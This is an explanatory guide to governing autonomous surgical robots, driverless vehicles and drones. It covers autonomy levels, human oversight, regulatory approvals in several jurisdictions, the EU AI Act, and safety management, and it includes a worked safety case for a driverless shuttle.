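# Governing autonomous surgical robots, road vehicles and drones: human oversight, records and incident reporting

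## Autonomy, oversight and the people involved

Surgical robots, automated road vehicles and drones do physical work that people used to do by hand, and software chooses the movements for part of that work. An organisation that uses such a machine has to decide who watches it and who can stop it. The organisation also has to keep records, report failures and show a regulator that it has done so. Medicine, road transport and civil aviation each have their own rules for this, which developed separately.

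In a knee replacement, a surgeon uses a scan to plan where the implant will sit. A robot then cuts the bone to fit while the surgeon stands by, ready to stop it. A driverless taxi picks up a passenger and steers, brakes and signals with nobody behind the wheel. Staff in an office can send the car guidance if it gets stuck. A delivery drone carries a parcel across town beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), meaning nobody in the crew can see the aircraft directly. One person on the ground may be following several such flights on a screen.

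### Two scales of autonomy

People call all three machines autonomous, but the word gives little idea of what the surgeon, the office staff or the person at the screen has to do. For cars, the usual reference is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers. It sorts driving features into six levels by dividing the work of driving into steering, managing speed, watching the road and responding to what is on it, and fallback. Fallback means dealing with a failure or with conditions the system cannot handle. From Level 3 upwards, the system does the whole driving task while it is running and is called an automated driving system (ADS).

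Medicine had no equivalent when Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed six levels for medical robots as "one possible framework".

| Level | Surgical robot (Yang and colleagues) | Road vehicle (SAE International) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The robot follows the surgeon's commands, as in remote operation | The driver does all the driving; the car may warn or briefly brake |
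| 1 | The surgeon has continuous control; the robot guides or constrains the tool | The system either steers or manages speed; the driver does the rest |
| 2 | The surgeon starts a specific task, and the robot does it under the surgeon's eye | The system steers and manages speed; the driver watches the road and supervises |
| 3 | The robot proposes a strategy, the surgeon chooses or approves it, and the robot works without close oversight | The system does all the driving within its operating conditions; a fallback user takes over when it asks |
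| 4 | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | The system does all the driving and the fallback within its operating conditions |
| 5 | The robot performs a whole operation with no human | As Level 4, wherever a typical driver could reasonably drive |

Operating conditions are the places, weather, speeds, patients or procedures for which the manufacturer has designed a system. The term for them in road rules is "operational design domain". A fallback user is a person, in the vehicle or remote, who must take over driving when the system signals them to.

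The two columns use the same level numbers for very different degrees of human supervision. A Level 4 surgical robot works like a trainee with a senior surgeon in charge, whereas a Level 4 car may drive while the person in it is asleep.

There is some disagreement about how autonomous surgical robots have become. In 2017 Yang and colleagues put some devices at Level 3 and called the Level 5 robot surgeon science fiction. In *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, the surgeon Jacobs (2026) says that robot-assisted surgery has reached Level 4, and points to robots that removed gallbladders without direct human intervention. He does not say whether the operations were on living patients, and he names no product on sale at that level. In *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, Agler (2026), an official of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes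 a surgical system that moves its own camera to keep a chosen instrument in the middle of the picture, which is probably Level 2 on Yang and colleagues' scale.

### Why a level does not measure safety

The manufacturer assigns a feature's driving level based on what the designers intended the system and the person to do, regardless of what either actually does. If a fallback user falls asleep in the driver's seat, that person is still the fallback user and the feature is still at Level 3. A prototype designed for Level 4 stays at Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it and sometimes has to intervene. SAE International states that the levels do not measure how well a system performs, and that no set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level.

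A level of driving automation means little without the operating conditions, and SAE International treats the two together as the proper description of a feature. Driverless airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades, on fixed courses behind physical barriers. A Level 3 feature for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build, even though its level is lower.

It also states that the numbers are not a ranking, but this appears on page 36 of a 41-page document, and readers who see a scale from 0 to 5 in a headline are likely to take it as one. An essay from Technology and Society argues that equating progress with more autonomy does little to inform public decisions about the benefits of automation.

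The surgical scale is less closely tied to risk. Yang and colleagues expect the danger of a harmful malfunction to grow as human oversight shrinks and the robot perceives and decides more, but they also warn that Level 3 can mean very different things in a surgical robot and in one that helps a person at home. From the level alone, a hospital can tell roughly what the surgeon's job is, but not how often the robot errs or what an error would do to the patient.

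### Three forms of oversight

Take a robot that closes a wound with a running suture, a single thread that makes a row of stitches.

Suppose the robot plans each stitch, shows it on a screen and waits for the surgeon's approval before moving the needle. This is called having a human in the loop, which means the machine cannot carry out an action until a person performs or approves it. A badly planned stitch can hurt the patient only if the surgeon approves it, which will sometimes happen. People tend to accept a machine's output even when their own judgement or other evidence contradicts it. Researchers call this automation bias, and Agler describes it as well documented across AI in healthcare.

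In Yang and colleagues' example of their Level 2, the surgeon marks where the suture should run and starts the robot, which then sews by itself while the surgeon watches and steps in as needed. This is supervisory control, so the robot places the stitch unless the surgeon intervenes. Agler lists two relevant risks: the robot may complete a mistake before anyone can interrupt it, and a person with less to do may lose track of the patient's state. Drivers have the same problem. According to the UN regulation on driver-assistance systems (EUR-Lex text), the better the system is, the more its driver will trust it and the less that driver will supervise it.

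In action without live supervision, the surgeon marks the line, starts the robot and leaves to see another patient. The robot must detect without help that the thread has snapped or the tissue has torn, and stop in a state that does no further harm. People still exercise judgement beforehand, when they choose the patient and task, and afterwards, when they inspect the wound. Level 4 cars already operate this way. A car that cannot continue brings itself to a mitigated risk condition, which SAE International and EU law call a "minimal risk condition". This is a stable state, usually a stop, for instance on the hard shoulder with the hazard lamps on.

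Real machines do not always fit one of these descriptions. A fallback user in a Level 3 car need not watch the road but must respond to a request to intervene, so the user's role falls between supervisory control and no supervision. A Level 3 surgical robot has a human in the loop for its plan, but perhaps nobody watching closely while it carries the plan out. A car can also have several features at different levels and switch between them during a trip. An organisation does better to decide the form of oversight for each action than to choose one for the whole machine.

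### Overrides, records and proof

A person overrides a machine by stopping it, correcting it or taking over from it. An override does not always take effect immediately. Under SAE International's scheme, driving features at Levels 1 to 3 disengage as soon as the user asks. At Levels 4 and 5 the system may delay disengaging, for example when the car is halfway round a tight curve or in a fast convoy with gaps too small for a human driver. Some vehicles have no driver controls, and a passenger may have only an emergency stop lever.

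An audit trail is a time-ordered record from which an outsider can reconstruct what the machine and the people did. A lot of data does not guarantee one. Jacobs notes that AI systems in surgery track every movement of the robot and the length of the operation, but not later complications or long-term outcomes. An investigator could replay the robot's movements from such a log without learning whether the patient was harmed.

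A safety management system is an organisation's documented and audited processes for finding, reducing and monitoring risk in its daily work. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) breaks a safety case for a car into claims, arguments and evidence. For a driverless taxi, one claim might be that it stops for pedestrians at night. The evidence might be results from simulation, a test track and public roads, and the argument would be the reasons those results apply to the streets where the taxi will run. The overall standard is that the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

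Japan's representative explained in March 2026 that the draft UN rules for automated driving rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach suits vehicles that will meet situations no test track can reproduce. It also demands a lot of the authority that reviews the safety case, because a weak argument can look much like a strong one until someone examines the evidence.

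The UN forum for vehicle rules approved the texts in June 2026, but the binding regulation, No. 185, is still a draft as of early December 2026. A United Nations treaty notice (2026), dated 30 July, gives the contracting countries six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than one-fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said the texts were expected to enter into force in roughly a month, which was too early for No. 185. EU law already requires makers of fully automated vehicles to have a safety management system.

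### The people and organisations

The manufacturer designs the machine, states its operating conditions and writes the instructions. The operating organisation, such as a hospital, taxi company or drone delivery firm, puts the machine to use. One company can be both, as when a taxi firm develops its own driving system and runs the fleet.

The front-line human is anyone who can act while the machine works, including surgeons, drivers, fallback users, drone pilots and people in some newer jobs. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) creates an on-board operator, who may switch the automated driving system (ADS) on or off, ask it to stop safely, or confirm a manoeuvre it proposes while the vehicle is stationary. A remote intervention operator may do the same from outside the vehicle, but neither operator may drive. The remote operator's work is therefore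 closer to remote assistance, in which a person gives information or advice while the system keeps driving, than to remote driving, in which a person outside the vehicle drives it.

A robot's distance from its operator does not determine how autonomous it is. Jacobs describes a surgeon in London who used a robot to remove the prostate of a patient in Gibraltar, more than 1,000 miles away. Remote operation of this kind, in which the robot follows the surgeon's commands, is Level 0 on Yang and colleagues' scale.

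The regulator sets requirements, decides whether to allow the product or the operation, and can act when something goes wrong. In the United States, the FDA does this for medical devices, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for vehicles and the Federal Aviation Administration for aircraft. An accident investigator only establishes why an accident happened and recommends changes. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents and some road crashes, but it cannot make rules. Keeping the two jobs separate lets the investigator criticise the regulator too.

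Jacobs asks whether the surgeon, the hospital, the manufacturer or the programmer would be accountable if an autonomous operation harmed a patient, and he wants an answer before any injury occurs. Current law on this depends heavily on the sector.

### What each sector regulates

As Yang and colleagues put it, the FDA regulates medical devices but not the practice of medicine. Clinicians and hospitals decide how to use an approved device. This division works while a surgeon makes the decisions. At Level 5, and possibly at Level 4, the robot would be both a device and a practitioner of medicine, and it is unclear who would then judge its competence. Yang and colleagues suggest that the FDA could certify the robot's design as safe while the medical profession licensed the robot, as it now licenses human surgeons.

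Rules for road vehicles focus on the vehicle and its maker. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examines how 81 federal vehicle safety standards apply to new designs, particularly those with an automated driving system (ADS). The EU regulation governs approval of the driving system but lets each member state regulate how the vehicles operate in traffic and in local transport services. A taxi company with a fully approved vehicle can therefore still face local rules on running it.

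Aviation regulators have long certified the operator, such as an airline, as well as approving the aircraft and licensing the pilots. To get its certificate, an airline must satisfy the authority about its training, maintenance and management. Regulators have extended this approach to many of the riskier drone operations, so a delivery firm can lose its permission to fly because of how it trains and supervises its staff, even when nothing is wrong with the drone.

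## Finding which approvals a deployment needs

An organisation usually needs more than one approval. A driverless taxi company in California needs a vehicle that meets federal standards, a state permit to put it on the road and another to carry paying passengers. Each approval covers a product, an organisation or a person, which determines who must apply. The manufacturer usually obtains product approvals, so a hospital that buys an approved robot can rely on the manufacturer's approval. A delivery firm that buys an approved drone still needs its own approval as an operator.

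Five questions, taken in order, will turn up most of what a deployment needs:

1. What will the machine do, where, and with whom watching?
2. Must an authority approve the product, or may the manufacturer certify it?
3. Does the organisation need a certificate, licence or permit of its own?
4. Does any individual need one?
5. Will the rules be in force on the first day of use, and would a planned change reopen any of the earlier questions?

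It is better to start with the intended use than with the product, because an approval covers a stated use. A new use can bring in a different authority or a different part of the law, so the approvals a manufacturer advertises may not cover it.

### Surgical robots in the United States

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines the route to market. Most surgical robots on sale are Class II, meaning moderate risk, and their makers normally use a 510(k) submission. The maker must show that the robot is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already lawfully on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The predicate may itself have reached the market through comparison with an older device.

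If the risk is moderate but no predicate exists, the maker can file a De Novo request. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new device type with its own special controls, such as required tests or labelling, and later products can use that device as their predicate. Class III devices need premarket approval (PMA). The maker must show, usually with clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective in its own right.

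Some devices with autonomous functions can use the ordinary route. Moon Surgical's Maestro, the self-moving surgical camera that Agler describes, has a 510(k) number, so the FDA cleared it by comparison with an existing device. But Agler warns that adding autonomy may change a device's classification, and that a former Class II device may then need a PMA.

Suppose a company sells a robot that copies the surgeon's hand movements, and adds software that places stitches by itself. The obvious predicate is the company's earlier model. That model never had to recognise torn tissue or decide when to stop, so the FDA may conclude that the new function raises different questions of safety. The 510(k) would then fail. The company could still try De Novo if special controls would manage the risk, and would otherwise need a PMA. A hospital that hears of a planned autonomy upgrade should ask which route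 the maker expects to take, because a PMA can add years.

Agler advises makers to consult the FDA early. A company can describe its plans in a pre-submission and get written feedback within about 70 days, which costs far less than redesigning a finished robot.

Planning software may need clearance too. The FDA does not regulate some programs that only make recommendations to clinicians. Agler lists four conditions for this exclusion, one of which is that the program does not process medical images. A program that plans a knee implant from a scan fails that condition.

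None of these approvals applies to the hospital or the surgeon. The surgeon needs a state medical licence and the hospital's permission to use the robot. To test an unapproved robot on patients in a study that poses significant risk, the sponsor needs an investigational device exemption from the FDA and the approval of an ethics board.

### Surgical robots in the European Union

The EU has no central counterpart to the FDA for medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, with III the highest. A manufacturer takes all but the lowest-risk devices to a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess them. If a device passes, the manufacturer puts the CE mark on it and may sell it in every member state.

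Autonomy can raise the class here as well. The regulation puts a therapeutic device in Class III if it has a built-in diagnostic function that significantly determines how the device manages the patient, and it gives closed-loop systems as an example. A robot that examines the tissue and changes its cut accordingly could fall under this rule, while one that cuts along a line the surgeon has drawn probably would not. The maker should agree on the class with its notified body before designing the clinical study, since Class III requires stronger clinical evidence.

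### Road vehicles: the two UN texts

Countries control new vehicles in two main ways. In Europe and Japan an authority approves a vehicle type before sale. In the United States the manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets the standards, and the regulator checks afterwards. The two texts on automated driving that the UN forum approved in June 2026 reflect this split.

UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement on type approval. An authority in one country examines the automated driving system (ADS) and grants the approval, and other countries that apply the regulation recognise it. The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. At a January 2026 session, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the Swiss representative asked whether the competence requirements for approval authorities would also apply to authorities that receive an approval from abroad. The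 British representative answered that they would apply only to the authority that grants it. A country could therefore admit a driverless car based on a safety-case review that its own officials need not be competent to carry out.

Nobody can obtain an approval under No. 185 yet, because the period for objections is still running. Press reports that the regulation took effect in July are wrong. Unless too many countries object, it will be adopted and enter into force on the same day, at the end of January 2027. A manufacturer will still have to check each country after that. According to the United Nations notice, a country that has objected is not bound, and one that agrees may give notice that it will start applying the regulation later.

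Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a separate 1998 agreement, which the United States has joined. It is a template for national law and authorises no vehicle by itself. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), after a successful vote each party is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of the text, and a party that decides it cannot do so gives written notice of the reason. National versions may differ a good deal. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that China's representative described a national regulation based on the draft but with additional and more detailed provisions.

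### Driverless vehicles in the EU and Great Britain

Until No. 185 takes effect, a maker of fully automated vehicles in the EU works under Regulation 2022/1426. The European Commission limited the original 2022 text to three uses:

- carrying passengers or goods within a predefined area;
- running between fixed points on a predefined route;
- parking without a driver in a predefined facility.

A privately owned car that can drive itself anywhere in Europe is not among them. A separate text, UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, covers cars that still need a fallback user.

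The maker applies to a national approval authority, which assesses the driving system directly or through a technical service. The application documents must include the operating conditions, the safety concept, the maker's test results and the circumstances in which the vehicle will call on a remote operator. This approval covers only the driving system, so the whole vehicle also needs type approval. Applicants should use the current consolidated version of the regulation, dated 24 March 2026.

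The member state grants permission to run a service. In Germany, for example, a 2021 law requires approval of both the vehicle and the operating area. A taxi company should therefore contact the national and local authorities while the manufacturer is still seeking type approval.

Great Britain covers both the product and the organisation in one statute, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The government will authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally, and a company must be responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. A business that runs vehicles with nobody in charge on board will need an operator licence. A separate permit covers automated passenger services, and the local taxi licensing authority must consent if the service resembles a taxi.

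Most of this depends on secondary legislation. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027, and would bring forward the passenger permits so that small pilots could start from spring 2026. A company planning a British service for early 2027 should assume that the service will run as a pilot.

### Self-certification and the Tesla Cybercab

No federal authority in the United States approves a car before sale. NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and the manufacturer certifies that its vehicle meets all that apply. Self-certification is quick, but a dispute over it may surface only once the vehicles are carrying passengers.

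Tesla's Cybercab, the current example, has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service with a small number of the cars in Austin, Texas, and told NHTSA that it had certified them. NHTSA opened an audit query the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will examine the process and technical data behind the certification and consider how far it depended on Tesla deciding that some standards do not apply to the car.

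The Cybercab, which has no brake pedal, would fail a brake-pedal standard that applies to every car, but not one that applies only to cars with pedals. The query covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and is not a finding that Tesla broke the law. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla has answered the agency's 21 questions, but that the public version of its response contains no information. Outsiders therefore cannot judge Tesla's reasoning.

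*Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026) contrasts Tesla's self-certification with the route taken by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, which petitioned NHTSA and won approval in July 2026. A petition takes time, but the company gets the agency's decision before it builds a business on the vehicle. Self-certification leaves the legal risk in place, and a fleet operator that buys such vehicles takes on part of it, since a finding of non-compliance could lead to a recall. A buyer should ask for the maker's reasoning on every standard the maker has treated as inapplicable.

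The standards are changing. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports that NHTSA has begun eight rulemakings in the past year, on subjects including brake pedals, wipers, lighting and mirrors, and that the existing standards remain in force until it finishes them. In June, the UN forum also adopted amendments to roughly 90 existing regulations. According to UN News, one effect is to keep the regulations applicable to vehicles without traditional driver controls.

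Federal certification covers the vehicle, and the states decide who may operate it on their roads. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for testing and deployment, and the Public Utilities Commission issues permits for passenger service. A 2025 Texas law requires companies to get state authorisation for commercial driverless operation. Other states require much less, so a company has to repeat this part of the search for each new state.

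### Drones in the United States

A small commercial drone usually flies under Part 107 of the federal aviation rules. The drone must weigh less than 55 pounds, and the pilot or an observer must normally keep it in sight. The main approval is a remote pilot certificate, which a person gets by passing a test. The drone must be registered but doesn't need an airworthiness certificate, and the company doesn't need a certificate.

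A drone parcel service needs more approvals than a drone roof inspection. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive the line-of-sight rule for some flights, but not for those that carry other people's property for payment. Delivery companies have therefore obtained air carrier certificates under Part 135, which the FAA wrote for charter and commuter airlines. The certificate covers the company, so the drone still needs its own approval or an exemption. Companies have also had to seek exemptions from rules that assume a crew on board, such as those about carrying manuals in the aircraft.

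Part 108, which the FAA proposed in August 2025, would replace many of these requirements for flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). A company would apply for a permit for smaller operations or a certificate for larger ones. The manufacturer would declare that the drone meets standards the FAA has accepted, which is a lighter process than full certification. The company would have to fill certain staff roles, but individual pilots would not need an FAA certificate.

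Part 108 is not yet law. On 10 July 2026, the FAA sent the final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations. Its substance was not public at the time, according to Harrison (2026) in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*. The rule was still under review on 3 December, four days before the statutory deadline, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The FAA had published the proposed rule almost a year after its deadline.

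The final text may differ from the proposal, particularly on the contested question of right of way. The FAA proposed that crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position should give way to drones in some circumstances, except near airports and over the most densely populated areas. It reopened public comment on this in January 2026. Ryan adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for avoiding collisions between drones and crewed aircraft. A company can prepare for Part 108, but any flight it schedules for the coming months must be permitted under the existing rules.

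### Drones in the European Union

EU law sorts drone flights into open, specific and certified categories. The EU's drone product regulation on EUR-Lex (2025) defines these as categories of operations, so the same aircraft can make an open flight in the morning and a specific one in the afternoon.

Open flights carry the lowest risk and need no authorisation. The drone must weigh less than 25 kilograms, stay within sight and normally fly no higher than 120 metres. The operator usually has to register, and the pilot must complete training for most drones.

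A flight that breaks any of those limits generally moves into the specific category, which covers most BVLOS delivery. The operator assesses the risks on the ground and in the air, proposes ways to reduce them, and applies to the national aviation authority for an operational authorisation. A declaration is enough for a few standard scenarios. An organisation with a strong enough safety system can obtain a light operator certificate, which may let it authorise its own flights.

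The certified category covers carrying people, flying large drones over crowds, and transporting dangerous goods that could endanger the public in an accident. Much as in conventional aviation, the authority certifies the aircraft and the operator, and any pilot needs a licence. A company that starts with parcels and later adds passengers will need new approvals for the aircraft, the operator and any pilot.

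### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act of 2024 applies across industries, on top of the sector rules. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems and include risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. AI in a regulated product is high-risk if the product needs assessment by an independent body and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself.

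Most surgical robots will meet both. The law firm Taylor Wessing expects the only exceptions to be a narrow group of devices that makers may certify themselves, such as certain Class I devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrowed the meaning of "safety component" by excluding AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes, but AI still counts if its failure would endanger health. A maker would therefore struggle to defend calling a self-moving surgical camera a convenience if losing the picture mid-operation could injure the patient.

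Which of the Act's duties apply directly then depends on the law that governs the product. Annex I of the Act lists medical device law in Section A, so the high-risk duties apply directly to medical AI. Section B lists motor vehicle law, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* shows, and the civil aviation regulation as far as it concerns unmanned aircraft, according to the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Almost none of the Act's duties apply directly to products covered by Section B. Instead, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle or aviation rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* extended this duty to more of the aviation regulation, adding a paragraph to that effect to seven articles, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*.

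A taxi or drone company can therefore look for AI requirements in its own sector's rules, while a surgical robot maker has to satisfy two laws. The device assessment is to include the AI requirements, so the maker does not need a separate AI assessment. But the notified body must be qualified under both laws, and existing device bodies have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act, only about six months before the duties begin.

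The amended dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for AI that is high-risk because of its use, for example in recruitment;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including surgical robots.

If a model is already on the market before the relevant date, its maker may keep selling new units until it significantly changes the design. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so a public hospital should find out whether it counts as a public authority. The exemption gives makers a reason to launch before August 2028 and to delay redesigns afterwards, which is a drawback for software that ought to improve with use.

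The treatment of medical devices may still change. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) records the medical technology industry's disappointment at not getting the exemption that industrial AI won in May. A separate Commission proposal of December 2025, which is not law, would move medical devices into Section B, as Osborne Clarke explains. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the European Parliament's health committee has since adopted a position that largely retains the wider proposal.

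The move might matter less to makers than the lobbying suggests. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, argues that it would not change what developers have to do, because the same requirements would return through device law. That depends on how closely the Commission copied the requirements into device law, and on when they would apply. Makers would be safer preparing for August 2028.

### Approvals and their status in early December 2026

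| Deployment | Approval | Who decides | Attaches to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical robot, US | 510(k), De Novo or PMA | FDA | Product | In force |
| Surgical robot, EU | Device certificate and CE mark | Notified body | Product | In force; AI Act duties from 2 August 2028 |
| Automated vehicle, UN Regulation No. 185 | Type approval | National approval authority | Product | Draft; end of January 2027 at the earliest |
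| Automated vehicle, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | None by itself | Each country | National law | Voted in June 2026 |
| Driverless vehicle, EU | Type approval under 2022/1426, plus national permission | Approval authority; member state | Product; operation | In force |
| Driverless vehicle, US | Self-certification, plus state permits where required | Manufacturer; states | Product; organisation | In force; Cybercab query opened in September 2026 |
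| Driverless vehicle, Great Britain | Authorisation, operator licence, passenger permit | Government, with local consent for taxi-like services | Product; organisation | Full Act planned for second half of 2027 |
| Drone within sight, US | Part 107 certificate | FAA | Person | In force |
| Drone delivery, US | Part 135 certificate, plus aircraft approval or exemption | FAA | Organisation; product | In force |
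| Drone beyond sight, US | Part 108 permit or certificate | FAA | Organisation; product | Under White House review |
| Drone, EU open category | No prior authorisation | None | None | In force |
| Drone, EU specific category | Authorisation, declaration or light operator certificate | National aviation authority | Organisation | In force |
| Drone, EU certified category | Certificates, and a pilot licence where relevant | Aviation authorities | Product; organisation; person | In force |

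## Assigning responsibility inside the organisation

An approval puts duties on a company or a hospital, and people there have to carry them out. For example, someone has to decide whether the shuttles run in fog, and someone must be able to halt the service at any hour without asking permission. A useful first document is a list of such decisions, naming the person responsible for each and a deputy who decides when that person is unavailable.

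### Safety management, from aviation to cars

The usual framework for organising this work is the safety management system, which comes from aviation. In 2013 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air transport, collected its rules for these systems in a single annex. The rules have four parts: a safety policy, risk management, assurance (checking that the precautions work) and promotion, which mostly means training and communication. Large US airlines have needed a safety management system since 2018. Part 135 carriers, including drone delivery companies with Part 135 certificates, have until 28 May 2027 to put one in place.

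US aviation rules also require an accountable executive, one person who has final authority over operations, controls the money and staff, and remains responsible for safety even after delegating tasks. Without that rule, a company can make its safety manager responsible for risks that only the finance director can pay to reduce.

UN Regulation No. 185 applies the same approach to carmakers. Under the draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the approval authority checks that the maker's safety policy sets out its principles, recognises the risks of the work over the whole life cycle, and describes who governs safety. The policy must also show commitment and explain how the company involves its staff. A proposed amendment recorded by GlobalAutoRegs would treat approval by the accountable executive as a sign of that commitment. The UN forum may adopt the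 guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation and UN* (2026).

These duties all fall on the manufacturer. A bus company that buys approved shuttles has no such duty under No. 185, although it chooses the route, staffing and maintenance. In aviation the operator needs its own system, and a road operator would be wise to build one even where national law does not require it.

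### The system step by step

Suppose a bus company runs a driverless shuttle at 20 km/h between a railway station and a hospital. The route includes a tram crossing. Control-room staff stay in contact with the shuttle over a mobile network, and the shuttle stops if it loses the connection.

The company begins by identifying hazards. People who know the vehicle and the route list what could hurt someone, and the safety manager logs each hazard and who is responsible for it. Drivers of the old bus may know things that the software engineers do not, such as that phones lose signal near the tram crossing. A shuttle that stops there because it has lost its connection could be hit by a tram.

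Keeping candid logs exposes a company to legal risk. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which lobbies for the US car industry, warned NHTSA that the records described in the UN texts would give opponents in American lawsuits a great deal of evidence. It wants to keep courts from treating internal safety analyses as admissions. Engineers probably write less when they expect to be cross-examined. But the protection the Alliance wants would deprive injured people of some of the best evidence of what the company knew.

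Risk assessment then estimates how likely each hazard is and how bad the result would be. If the shuttle loses its link 100 times a year and the crossing takes up 2% of the route, the company should expect about two stops on the crossing a year, assuming the losses are spread evenly. The drivers' knowledge suggests that losses are more common there, so the real number is probably higher. Even two stops a year is too many, because a collision with a tram could kill several passengers.

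The best control is a route with no crossing, which removes the hazard. Failing that, the manufacturer could program the shuttle to check the link before entering the crossing, and to clear the crossing before stopping if the link drops after it has entered. The weakest control is telling control-room staff to watch the crossing, because it depends on someone paying attention at the right moment. The hazard's owner records which control the company chose and who accepted the remaining risk.

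Once the service is running, the company monitors whether the controls work. Crashes and injuries are lagging indicators, recorded only after harm has occurred, while leading indicators, such as near misses, appear earlier. A European Commission paper of October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, reports tests of two possible indicators on driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. The data came from human drivers, so these indicators may not work for a shuttle. The bus company would also want an indicator specific to its service, such as the number of link losses within 50 metres of the crossing.

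Change control means that someone checks, before a change, whether it undermines the earlier analysis. A new mobile phone contract could move the gaps in coverage, so the purchasing department needs to know that the safety manager must approve it. The manufacturer's software updates need a separate plan. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands proposed an AI management system for carmakers in October 2026 that would cover data, model development and change control, partly to avoid a new approval for each model update. Carmakers would then rely on their own change control to catch bad updates.

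Finally, the accountable executive meets the safety manager at fixed intervals to review the log, the indicators and any overdue actions. The executive makes the decisions in this management review because the safety manager can report that the crossing needs a better antenna but often cannot approve the purchase. The minutes should record each decision, the person responsible and the date. Independent audits then check whether the system works as the documents describe.

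The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that rules about process set no minimum level of safety, because the result depends on the judgement of the people involved. This is correct, since a company can follow every required process and still accept a foolish risk. The UN texts therefore also require a safety case for the particular system. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, supports requiring both, arguing that a company needs a process to keep its safety claims valid as its software changes.

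### A safety case for one claim

A full safety case for a shuttle contains many claims. The bus company's claim about lost data links might look like this, with invented figures:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | When the shuttle loses its data link, it stops within 16 metres, or just beyond the tram crossing if it cannot stop before it, and stays there until a trained person releases it |
| Argument | The shuttle detects the loss and brakes without outside help; a separate timer applies the brakes if the main computer fails to respond |
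| Evidence | 300 test stops with the link cut at different points on the route; an analysis of brake and timer failures; a survey of safe stopping places |
| Assumptions | The road is not icy; following drivers leave enough room; a failed link goes silent |
| Defeating observation | The shuttle travels more than 16 metres after its last up-to-date message, except to clear the crossing, or stops on the tracks |

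At 20 km/h, the shuttle travels roughly 16 metres before stopping when a message goes missing. It waits one second for the message before it reacts, covering 5.6 metres, then brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, which is gentle enough for standing passengers. Braking takes v²/2a, or about 10.3 metres.

Three hundred successful tests are still consistent with a failure rate of about 1%, because the upper 95% confidence limit after n independent tests with no failures is roughly 3/n. At 100 link losses a year, that could mean an average of one failed stop a year. The company would need thousands of tests to rule this out by testing alone, so its argument also relies on the separate timer.

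The assumption that a failing link goes silent is the most likely to be wrong. A congested network may keep delivering messages several seconds late. The timer still detects traffic, so it does not trigger, and operators in the control room could see an empty road after a child has stepped onto it. If the logs show such a delay even once, the claim no longer holds, and the company has to suspend the service or fix the fault, for instance by making the shuttle check the time stamp on each message.

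HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle engineering company, proposed splitting this work for low-speed automated vehicles, with the manufacturer submitting a system safety case and the operator a deployment safety case. For the shuttle, the manufacturer would answer for the timer and the brakes, and the bus company for the stopping places, the signal survey and the people who release the vehicle. The split is sensible as long as each side sees the other's assumptions, because the manufacturer may have assumed good signal coverage on a route it has never visited.

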